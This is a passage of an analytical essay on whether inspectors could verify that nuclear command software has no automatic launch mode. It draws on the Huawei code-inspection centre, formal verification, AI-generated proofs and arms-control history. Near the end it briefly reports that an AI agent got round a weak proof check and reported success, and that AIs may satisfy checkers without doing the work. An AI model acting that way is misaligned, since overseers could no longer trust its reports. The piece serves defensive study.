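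Faster equipment could solve that problem, since at a million tests per second the testing would take 13 days. But a real program also responds to the order of events. If its behaviour depends on two successive readings of the same 40 inputs, there are 2^80 cases, and a million tests per second would take about 38 billion years. Real sensor messages also contain times, positions and speeds, not just yes-or-no values.

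Engineers normally test a sample of the possible input combinations. This works fairly well for accidental faults, which often affect many combinations. A fault that appears in one case in a thousand will almost certainly show up in ten thousand random tests. But a deliberate trigger can respond to a single combination. With 40 on/off inputs, a year of random tests at a thousand per second would have about a 3% chance of hitting it. An analyst who initially saw a 20% chance that an automatic launch mode existed would still put it at 19.5% after a year of tests that found nothing.

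The host can also make the trigger depend on something the tests will not include, such as a secret code or a date. An automatic launch mode is normally switched off, so even a perfectly simulated nuclear attack would produce no launch order unless the inspectors had found the switch. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during emission tests, and inspectors without access to the software missed this for years, as Kütt recounts in *Arms-Control Lessons from the Volkswagen Scandal* (2015).

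### What inspectors would have to establish

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into *running code*, the machine instructions that the computer executes. To conclude that a command system has no automatic launch mode, inspectors would need good evidence on seven points, ranging from the source code to the system as a whole.

| What inspectors must establish | Evidence that could support it |
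|---|---|
| The host has handed over all the source code | The inspectors can build a complete, working program from it |
| The running code comes from that source | The inspectors' own build matches the program on the machine |
| Every deployed computer runs that code | Copies taken from machines that the inspectors choose at short notice |
| Neither the hardware nor its firmware (built-in control software) alters what the code does | Laboratory examination of sample equipment |
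| No setting, data table or key switches the mode on | Copies of the settings in use, and a proof that covers every possible setting |
| Nothing changes after the inspectors leave | Seals, repeat visits and records of the approved files |
| No second system exists elsewhere | Intelligence, insiders, and an account of everything that can produce a valid order |

A host that wants to cheat will do so where the inspectors are least likely to notice. If they would catch cheating 99% of the time on six of these points but only 30% of the time on the seventh, a well-informed host will cheat on the seventh. The real detection rate is then 30%, and inspecting the other six more thoroughly does not raise it.

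To meet the earlier target of cutting a 20% suspicion to 1%, inspectors who always clear an innocent state could miss a hidden mode no more than 4% of the time. This limit has to hold for every row of the table.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The closest precedent comes from telephone networks. In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where analysts examined the source code of equipment it sold to British operators. Huawei owned the centre, but the British government vetted the staff to the same level as its intelligence services, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say over which products the analysts examined. A board chaired by the head of the NCSC, with a Huawei executive as deputy, published a report every year.

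The analysts who inspected Huawei's equipment had far better conditions than inspectors of a nuclear command system could expect. Huawei had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted to keep selling in Britain. The equipment was in British networks, where the operators could reach it. The analysts also had years to learn how Huawei worked.

They still had great difficulty with the first two rows of the table. In 2011 they tried to build one of Huawei's products from the source code and match the result to the program the company shipped. They failed because the delivery team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the source code related to features British operators had bought, according to the *Annual Report 2020* (2020) of the Oversight Board for HCSEC, the Banbury centre. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017. The inspectors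 had therefore been reading incomplete code for about six years, though apparently nobody intended to deceive them. Attempting the build was a good way to find this out, because a missing file tends to stop a build but is easy to overlook when reading.

Analysts who had Huawei's complete source code still could not confirm that the running code was built from it. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes build computers that still held source code from earlier jobs, and obsolete tools, some of which could produce different machine instructions from the same source. With such tools, two honest builds may differ, so a mismatch is weak evidence of cheating. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the code the analysts had read was the code used in British networks. One broadband product had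 been matched to its source the year before, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that they did not have.

By the end of 2019, however, the analysts had matched eight product builds, and the HCSEC Oversight Board accepted this as grounds for confidence that they had inspected those specific products as deployed. The board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei met the standard for eight builds during 2020 as well. Matching source to running code is therefore possible, even for large and untidy commercial software. But a centre with roughly 40 staff took about eight years to get from its first attempt to its first eight builds. The work could go much faster for a nuclear command system whose owner kept its build tools in good order from the start.

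Even a perfect match would only have shown that the analysts were reading the right code. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that a match "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". The code was also hard to read. One version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. Huawei's own rules required programmers to copy data with safe functions, which check that the data will fit. The analysts found lines that redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, and anyone reading the rest of the program would have seen only the safe name.

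The board thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice from their own company. If programmers will do that to satisfy an internal rule, a state could do it to protect a secret weapon system, which supports Lin's view that disguise is easy. But the analysts found those lines, and the Banbury centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018 alone.

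They were also looking for any weakness in a wide range of products. Inspectors of a command system would have one narrow question, so they could ignore most of the code once they had shown that it could not affect launch orders.

The inspections never fully cleared the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2017 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks, and the next two reports repeated the phrase. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, but a deliberate defect can look the same in code as a careless mistake. A programming error that lets an outsider take control of a program could serve as a hidden launch mode, and whoever planted it could claim it was an accident. Inspectors of a command system would therefore have to worry about ordinary bugs as well as suspicious features.

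### Rice's theorem and its limits

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt inspection. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no general method can correctly decide whether every given program has it. Issuing a launch order without a human act is one such behaviour.

It is easy to see why for launch orders. Take any program P that has nothing to do with missiles, and add one line after it:

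```
run(P)
issue_launch_order()
```

An instruction to issue a launch order can be added to the end of any program P that has no such instruction of its own. The combined program then issues the order only if P finishes. A method that could always tell whether a program will issue a launch order could therefore also tell whether any such P will finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

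(A real computer has limited memory, so in principle somebody could work through every state it can be in. In practice this is hopeless, because a single kilobyte of memory has far more possible states than the universe has atoms.)

The theorem rules out a method that always gives an answer and works on every program, but inspectors do not need either property. They can use a tool that sometimes returns "cannot tell" and treat that result as a failed inspection. A host that wants to pass then has to write its launch software simply enough for the tool to handle. This considerably undermines Lin's argument, because an automatic launch mode is easy to disguise when the host may write whatever it likes and inspectors must find it, but much harder when the host must show that the software has none.

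### Proving that a program needs a human

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically, with a computer checking every step, that a program meets a written specification. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, contrasts it with tests, which check only selected inputs. A proof covers every input its assumptions allow.

A code inspection can rule out an automatic launch without testing every combination of inputs. Suppose that one of the 40 inputs shows whether an officer has turned a key, and that only one instruction in the program can send a launch order. If the computer can reach that instruction only after confirming that the key has been turned, then no combination of the other 39 inputs can send the order without the key. This argument takes a few lines and covers all the cases that would have taken 35 years to test. Most of the work is showing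 that there is only one such instruction and that no error elsewhere lets the computer skip the check.

The best-known example of verification on this scale is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs may do with the computer's memory and devices. It has 8,700 lines of C code and about 600 lines of lower-level code. According to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the proof runs to about 200,000 lines and the original work took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work by people with PhD-level training. At that rate, a command system of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years.

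The seL4 project also shows how inspectors could avoid some of the trouble that the British had with Huawei. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes proofs that reach down to the binary machine code. If inspectors can prove what they need about the machine code, they don't have to trust the compiler, and it matters much less whether the host has supplied all the source code or managed its build computers well.

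A proof can also cover settings. A launch rule could be an entry in a data table that the program reads and applies, rather than part of the program itself. Huawei's products offer a milder example of how much a setting can change. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that, while fixing a set of serious vulnerabilities, the company added a command that switched off some of the product's protective checks. Tests with the normal settings would not have shown what happened after someone used that command. A proof can treat every setting and table entry as another input and show that none of them lets an order out without the key. If the software is too flexible for such a proof, the inspectors have learned that someone could enable the mode just by changing the data.

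However, a proof covers only the properties that someone has specified. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on a collection of security programs for which an automatic prover had established 49,280 conditions. One program derived its encryption keys in the wrong order and still met every condition, because "the relevant property had never been specified". Other checks caught such errors, including tests against other people's software and human review of the specifications.

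A more basic problem with the specification for a launch system is that a computer cannot detect a human act, only a voltage on a wire or a message with the right code. Inspectors could prove that no order goes out without a signal on the input for the officer's key switch. But if the host has wired the nuclear explosion detectors to the same input, they can send that signal with no officer present. The software and the proof would be identical in both cases, so someone would still have to trace the wire.

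### When part of the program is learned

Neural networks are harder to inspect than ordinary programs. Lin explains that people can, at least in principle, follow an ordinary program from input to output, because a programmer wrote its instructions. A network's behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers set during training. An inspector could read every number and still not know which sensor readings would make the network report an attack.

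Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside such networks. Fujimoto and Benz judge that its methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts across the field would accept. Formal proof is also difficult, because it needs a complete specification. The rule "no order without the key" is easy to state precisely, but nobody can define exactly what an attack looks like in radar data.

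How much this matters depends on what the network can control. If it only reports attacks, and a short ordinary program then requires the officer's key, inspectors do not need to explain how the network works. It may give a false alarm, which is dangerous, but it cannot launch anything. If the network can send messages to the transmitter, or can write and run other programs, inspectors would have to rule out every harmful message it might send. A state that wanted others to check its command system would therefore keep learned networks out of the path of the launch order, and inspectors who found one there would have good reason to refuse approval.

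### What AI has changed

Until recently, the best objection to such an inspection was the labor it required, since few governments would devote thousands of person-years to proving properties of software for a rival's benefit. In 2026, AI systems made that objection much weaker.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the size of the result, which is about 900 times as long as the seL4 proof. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, and security properties are usually narrower than the full correctness that the seL4 team proved. Still, the proofs cover the machine instructions of widely used software, much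 of which was not designed for verification.

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote more than three million lines of proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal, again down to machine instructions. Signal is closer to the nuclear case than most software because a program that accepts or rejects launch orders also has to handle codes and messages correctly.

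In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system. Their proofs rely on a detailed formal model of the processor that includes interrupts, memory access by other devices and power failures. This detail matters for inspection because a program that is safe on an idealised computer may misbehave when the power fails halfway through a step.

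The xv6 project also shows that people need to read only a small part of a huge proof. The proof has 1.6 million lines, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that most of them are irrelevant to a reader as long as the proof checker accepts them and they establish the main theorem. If the agents describe one part of the system wrongly in a way that conflicts with another part, the checker rejects the whole proof. Inspectors could concentrate on the statement of the theorem, the model of the processor and the checker.

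The host could therefore write the proofs with its own AI, and the inspectors would only have to run the checker. The host would not have to send its code to a foreign company's servers, and even a fairly weak AI would be useful, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on modest local equipment, and it proved about 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The previous best published result was 27%, achieved by the much larger GPT-4 on a different set of theorems. Models like those that verified Signal and the 123 libraries can do far more, and a nuclear-armed state could presumably obtain something comparable for its own use.

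But the people who normally use proof checkers are not trying to fool them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean, notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept a false proof. It recommends extra tests on AI-written proofs, since an AI may look for a way to satisfy the checker without doing the work. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an AI agent got round a weak check and reported success. A government hiding an automatic launch mode would have more reason than any AI agent to search for such weaknesses.

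Several independently written checkers would reduce this risk, because the same false proof would have to pass all of them. Both sides would also need to trust the tools. Kütt argues that everyone should have access to the source code and hardware designs of arms control equipment. The source code of Lean and of Rocq, the checker used for xv6, is already public.

AI also helps with programs that nobody has proved correct. It can read millions of lines without losing focus, and would be good at spotting a safe name that someone has redefined to mean something unsafe. But a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a proof, especially if the host has already run the same AI on its code and removed whatever it found.

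### The links that no proof reaches

When proofs are easy to produce, an automatic launch mode is much harder to disguise, so a cheating host would probably focus on the items in the table that depend on access to buildings and machines. AI has done little to help with those.

Among other things, a code inspection would have to show that every deployed computer runs the approved code. Suppose a state has 500 command computers and has put an automatic mode on one. Inspectors who examine 50 at random have only a 10% chance of finding it. They would have to examine 480 to reduce the risk of missing it to 4%. Sampling works better for missile treaties, because a violation has to involve many missiles to be worthwhile. Some of the computers will also be on submarines or mobile launchers, which their owners deliberately make hard to find.

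The machines may be meant to run different programs. In 2019 the Banbury analysts had to examine five versions of one Huawei base station used by four British operators. Military systems that different services bought over several decades are unlikely to be more uniform.

Hardware poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. When American sanctions led Huawei to replace American parts in its products, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported early signs that the analysts would need to work harder on hardware to reach the same confidence, and that this might limit how many products they could cover. Inspectors can take a sample circuit board apart in a laboratory, but this may destroy it, and the host would have to accept the loss. They would then have to assume that the boards still in service are the same. In Britain, Huawei was late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the analysts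 requested in 2020. The Oversight Board was satisfied that this had done no harm, but a host that kept inspectors waiting at a command post would have time to change the equipment.

Even if the inspectors overcame all this on the day of their visit, the host could install different software the following week. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests protecting approved code against later tampering, for instance with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. But states also have honest reasons to change their software. AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, as Anthropic notes, so an army that froze its command software to satisfy an inspection agreement would leave it open to attack. Updates can also be extensive, and Huawei's often replaced a large part of a product. Each update to command software would need a new check. Where a proof exists, AI could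 make that check quick, but only for updates that the host declares.

The last item in the table, the absence of a second system, would be the hardest to show. Inspectors know roughly where to look for everything else, but here they would need evidence about every building, vehicle and satellite they had not been shown. They could narrow the search by starting with the missiles. Any hidden system has to send the launchers an order that passes as genuine, so inspectors might account for every device that holds launch codes and examine the receivers in the silos. However, someone can copy a code without leaving a trace, and few secrets matter more to a nuclear-armed state than how its missiles authenticate orders.

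Perimeter was this kind of second system. Inspectors could have proved every program in the General Staff's central command post correct without learning anything about the radio station Blair described.

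## Why states keep nuclear command software secret

All of these checks require the host state to open its command system to foreigners. Gubrud and Altmann expect states to find that far too intrusive. A state might refuse for any of several reasons, and some are much easier to address than others.

### What an enemy could learn

An enemy who had the code could search it for flaws, then use one in a crisis to block a genuine launch order or send a false one. The analysts who inspected Huawei's equipment reported the flaws they found, but a hostile government would keep any it found secret. Kimball (2026) warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that adding AI to nuclear operations could give attackers more ways into command systems.

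The worry that inspectors will find flaws in the code is serious, but it shrinks as the code improves. A host can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own software before inspectors arrive, and a program with mathematically proven properties has fewer of them. Secrecy is also a poor substitute for fixing flaws, because spies may steal the code anyway. The worry is most serious for old, untidy software, which most nuclear-armed states probably have.

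The best reason for keeping launch software secret is that it has to contain rules about whose orders count. These may show which command posts take over if the capital is destroyed, in what order, and how long each one waits. An enemy planning to kill the leadership in a surprise attack would want to know this. Better programming does not help, because clear, well-organised code would only make the arrangements easier for the enemy to follow. A state that had revealed its reserve command posts might need years to build new ones, whereas a programmer can repair a software flaw in days.

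Protecting launch codes and target lists is a weaker reason to keep the software secret. Well-designed software stores both as data, separate from the program, so inspectors could read the source code without seeing either. But inspectors would also want copies of the settings in use on real machines, and the secrets may be harder to separate from those.

Shared networks make inspection increasingly difficult. In October 2024 the commander of American nuclear forces spoke of "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", and Kimball reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate their command systems. Inspectors of a merged network would also learn about conventional forces, and if allies' sensors fed into it, their governments would have to agree to the inspection. States can avoid some of these problems by keeping the systems separate. Kimball wants the AI used in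 warning and launch systems to stay physically disconnected from launch authority to prevent accidents, which would also leave inspectors with less to examine.

### When a check reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general theory of why such worries prevent agreements. Arms races are expensive, so a deal to stop one could leave both sides better off, yet states make few of these deals. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with cheating, and their government may use what they learn in an arms race or a war. They say fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why deals are so rare, because a state could always admit more inspectors until the other side was satisfied.

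In one model of arms control, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. For a deal to work, the chance of detection must be high enough to deter cheating, but the inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting the cheating was, and detection would never have to be certain.

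Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when secret arming succeeds. That suits a state that wants to bargain with a new weapon, but an automatic launch mode could stay hidden for years. A simpler version of their first requirement fits this case better. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors find the mode, *L* what its owner loses if they do, and *G* what the owner gains if they don't. Cheating does not pay if

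```
p × L ≥ (1 − p) × G      which means      p ≥ G / (G + L)
```

Suppose a state would gain four times as much from hiding an automatic launch mode as it would lose if caught. Inspectors then need at least an 80% chance of detecting the mode to deter cheating. If the mode sits in one place and inspectors would recognise it on sight, they have to read 80% of the code, chosen at random. If the host can safely show only 30%, the two sides cannot agree. But if a better method gives the same chance of detection from only 20% of the code, they could agree on any share between 20% and 30%.

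The table adds two variations. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Code inspectors must read | Code the host can safely show | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read at random | 80% | 30% | No |
| A better method | 20% | 30% | Yes |
| A better method, but the code it needs describes the chain of command | 20% | 10% | No |
| Inspectors read at random, but the gain from cheating is only a quarter of the loss | 20% | 30% | Yes |

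The third row is the most worrying for command software. Inspectors could skip most of the program, but they would need to see the code that determines whether an order goes out, and an enemy would most want to read that same code.

The last row is more encouraging. If the gain from a hidden mode is small, a modest risk of exposure could be enough to deter cheating. But that risk alone would not reassure a rival. If a rival put the chance of a hidden mode at 20%, and an inspection with a 20% chance of finding it found nothing, the rival would still put the chance at about 17%. To be reassured, the rival would also have to believe that the other government saw little to gain from cheating.

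Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq suggests that a state may refuse inspection even when it has no active weapons programme to hide. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons, and the uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war.

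A nuclear-armed state would have good reason to refuse to show its command software whether or not the software contained an automatic launch mode. A refusal should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of whether such a mode exists.

States sometimes use secrecy to hide weakness, even from friendly states. In the early 1930s Britain opposed arms inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run so low. Ministers feared that France would discover how little a British promise of protection was worth. A government with decrepit command computers might be similarly reluctant to show them to anyone.

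### Hard to distinguish and widely shared

Some technologies make this conflict worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts 24 weapon technologies by two properties. One is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

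Battleships were widely used but easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspectors. Plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so outsiders cannot easily tell what they are for. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors of a reactor learn little about a country's army, and most states have accepted such inspections. Arms control has the worst prospects when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology in it. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The United States later resisted adding inspections, partly to protect its own biological defence work.

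Vaynman and Volpe's scheme applies to command software only by analogy. They leave out communications and cryptography because neither is a weapon. They also compare military uses with civilian ones, while a ban on automatic launch would have to distinguish one military use from another. Still, it is hard to think of anything less distinguishable than two command posts that differ in a single connection. One of their tests is how fast a permitted use can become a banned one, and switching a command post to automatic launch might take seconds.

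The other property depends on how a state builds its system. Keeping nuclear command separate from everything else makes the system more like a reactor, while merging nuclear and conventional networks moves it towards the dead zone. A technology's position can also change over time. In 1964 American negotiators could not easily tell Soviet space rockets from missiles, but by the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger and had their own launch sites.

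Even a separate command system would be more sensitive than a reactor. Vaynman and Volpe expect inspections to do limited damage when a technology has few uses, because the inspectors learn little about anything else. But inspectors of a nuclear command system might learn enough to put the whole deterrent at risk, even if they learned nothing about tanks or ships.

A government may also cite secrecy to avoid an agreement it doesn't want. The superpowers failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much. But SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, written in the mid-1980s, cites an analysis that found that many administration officials opposed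 any such agreement, and notes that other analysts had made a strong case that a ban would be highly verifiable. Both accounts may be partly right. A government that says its command code is too secret to show may mean it, or it may want to keep an automatic mode available. One way to find out is to offer a verification method that protects the secret and see whether the government still refuses.

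### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

The Soviet Union eventually dropped its refusal to allow inspection before disarmament, which its negotiators had treated as espionage for most of the Cold War. They had reason to be suspicious. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. The plan might have calmed fears of surprise attack, but it would also have shown the United States where Soviet nuclear forces were. SIPRI points out that the United States already had the weapons to attack those forces and mainly lacked accurate information about their location. A launch program that listed the reserve command posts would help an attacker in the same way.

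The Soviet position on verification was always somewhat less rigid than its reputation. SIPRI cites a count in which six of nine Soviet verification proposals and 20 of 22 American ones included some intrusive monitoring, although both sides sometimes made offers they expected the other to reject. In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets.

In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet position changed in 1986. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman describe a Politburo meeting that August about inspections of conventional forces. Marshal Akhromeev, who by one account had turned down the automatic trigger for Perimeter, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised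 the Soviet divisions in Europe were, and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that the resistance had basically been "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". The leaders had concluded that much of the secrecy did more to spare the military embarrassment than to protect the country from attack.

By April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing highly intrusive inspections himself. His chief negotiator boasted that Moscow wanted inspectors inside the missile factories, while the Americans would have stopped at the gates. Some of this was probably bluff, but it forced Washington to consider what Soviet inspectors would see in America. Officials worried about exposing stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Critics inside the government called the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because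 it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

On 24 August 1987 the United States cut back its demands. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), published four days later, reports that it now wanted short-notice inspections at only a handful of declared sites and none in Europe. Dewey, a sceptic about Soviet intentions, saw no sign at the talks that Moscow would accept meaningful inspections. In December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which provided for several kinds of on-site inspection and permanent monitoring at the gates of one production plant on each side. The following year each country let the other's scientists measure the force of a nuclear explosion at its test site, to try out methods for checking limits on tests.

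Better politics and better instruments made this possible, including a neutron detector that distinguished the SS-20 from the SS-25. Moscow remained wary of instruments that might reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman report that it later accused the Americans of using another scanner to take images a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

### Is command software different?

Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This gave away less than it seems, because satellites could already see many of those bases. Showing command code could reveal things satellites cannot see, such as who takes command after the capital is destroyed.

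Someone who copies a program has all of it and can have an AI study it for years, whereas a missile inspector goes home with notes and a few measurements. The host state could reduce this risk by keeping the code on its own premises, though inspectors would still remember what they had read.

Protecting flaws and launch codes during an inspection of command software differs from protecting missile secrets mainly in degree. The host can repair the flaws, keep the codes elsewhere and control what leaves the room. The chain of command is harder to protect. Under the INF Treaty, a detector could measure the number of warheads in a canister without revealing the missile's design, because the two facts were separate. Inspectors of command software need to know that every route to a launch order passes through a person, but the routes themselves are secret. These facts are closely connected, though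 it is possible to state that every route passes through a person without naming any of the routes. If some method could establish that statement without revealing more, protecting the chain of command would also differ from protecting missile secrets in degree.

States also would not have to begin with their most secret systems. Baker finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors visited research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

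### When a state wants others to wonder

Even with a perfect verification method, a state may want secrecy so that its rivals are unsure what it would do. A rival that thinks a surprise attack might trigger an automatic response has one more reason not to attempt it. A state with no automatic mode could therefore benefit from the suspicion that it has one, and a successful inspection would remove that suspicion.

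The size of any benefit depends on whether people find automatic threats more convincing than ordinary ones. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war with another nuclear power is threatening something close to suicide, so the other side may not believe it. That reason for doubt doesn't apply to a computer, which has no fear of death. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether this makes a difference, using three survey experiments in Britain.

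Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he gives the order to his military in the usual way. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should join a NATO attack anyway.

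| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| What each person read | One version | One version | Both versions, in random order |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
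| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of those who read about the automatic system strongly opposed attacking, compared with 10.9% of the others. Under both threats, between 42% and 47% still supported an attack. The second experiment used milder wording that dropped the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and the effect on support for an attack was no longer statistically significant.

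The politicians gave the strangest answers, because they thought a nuclear attack was equally likely in both versions but were less willing to risk one when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought that backing down from an automatic threat would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the three experiments together support only the modest conclusion that automation may make a threat somewhat more effective in some crises.

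The design probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in practice. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin's order was real, and in the automatic version they had also confirmed that the system was on. Real agencies would find this very hard, as the long dispute over Perimeter suggests. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty could weaken the threat, though they expect some effect as long as people think the claim might be true.

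A state that wanted an automatic mode to frighten others would have to tell them about it, as the Soviet official Oleg Belyakov proposed in 1985. Under a ban, announcing the mode would reveal the violation without any need for inspectors. A secret mode could only make retaliation more certain, which officers in a protected bunker can also do. The gain from secret cheating, *G* in the formula above, is therefore probably small.

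Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand" to deter an attack on Washington, as Schwartz and Horowitz mention in their article on the study. Such a system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows or suspects that it exists.

Verification is difficult mainly because a state can easily create suspicion that it has an automatic launch mode. A government without one could hint that it had one, or decline to deny it. It would then refuse even an inspection that gave only a yes-or-no answer, because it would be hiding the "no". A state could also pass every inspection for years and then announce during a crisis that it had switched on a new automatic mode. The inspections would have shown that the mode was absent in the past, but its rivals would still have to decide whether to believe the announcement.

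Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim to have an automatic launch mode more believable by demonstrating the system. A missile test alone would not be enough, so the state might have to show its rivals some of the code. Proving that it had obeyed a ban would be harder, because it would have to show that no route from the sensors to a launch order existed, rather than show one that worked.

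## Checking part of the system without reading all the code

A state might be able to show that its system has no automatic route to launch without letting anyone read the whole program. Inspectors could examine only the part that issues launch orders, or rely on an instrument or a mathematical proof instead of reading the code themselves. This would weaken two premises of the argument against verification, because inspectors would no longer have to read all the running code and states would have less reason to keep them out.

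### Opening only the part that issues orders

In a 2021 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Matthew Mittelsteadt pointed out that a weapon's software is divided into subsystems. A drone, for example, has separate ones for navigation, fuel, communications, targeting and firing. To check that it cannot fire without a human, inspectors would open only the firing subsystem, which he calls a *verification zone*. The rest, including the operating system, would stay closed in *quarantine zones*. The inspectors would then trace where the firing subsystem's commands can come from. If a command can come from a quarantine zone, they could not clear the drone, because they would have to assume that AI controls whatever they cannot see.

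Mittelsteadt's method was meant to find AI, but it works equally well for a launch rule written in ordinary logic. Inspectors don't need to know what is in the part of the system closed to them if nothing in it can trigger a launch order.

Here is a much simplified launch chain. The "order unit" is the device that adds the secret codes and releases the order, and the square brackets mark the verification zone.

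```
sensors --> warning computer --> leader's screen

planning computer --> [ checkpoint --> order unit <-- key panel ] --> transmitter --> launchers
```

The warning computer can influence the order unit only through a person who looks at the screen and turns a key. If inspectors find a cable from the warning computer to the order unit, the system fails the inspection, whatever the host says the cable is for. The host can then remove the cable or let inspectors examine the warning computer too.

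The planning computer does need a connection, because an order has to specify which attack plan to carry out. Mittelsteadt would put a *checkpoint* there, a short program that lets through only certain kinds of message. In his drone example, a navigation AI could send target coordinates through the checkpoint but not the instruction to fire. In the launch chain, the planning computer could send a plan but not release it. Inspectors could read a program this short in full, or check a proof that it is correct.

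The closed operating system is a weakness in his scheme. He leaves it closed because states guard it carefully, but an operating system normally controls the memory of every program on its computer. A rigged one could write a launch instruction into the order unit's memory, bypassing the checkpoint. The order unit would therefore need its own computer, with a small operating system that inspectors could examine. The seL4 core shows that people can prove a system of this kind correct.

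Few existing systems have such clean divisions, and Mittelsteadt expected states to introduce them gradually as they replaced old equipment. The zone may also contain some of the secrets that states most want to protect, because the order unit has to identify whose keys are valid. Designers could give every authorised command post an identical order unit and keep the list of posts elsewhere. Inspectors could then read the program without learning who takes over if the capital is destroyed, though they would still need to know how many order units exist.

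### A switch that only a hand can move

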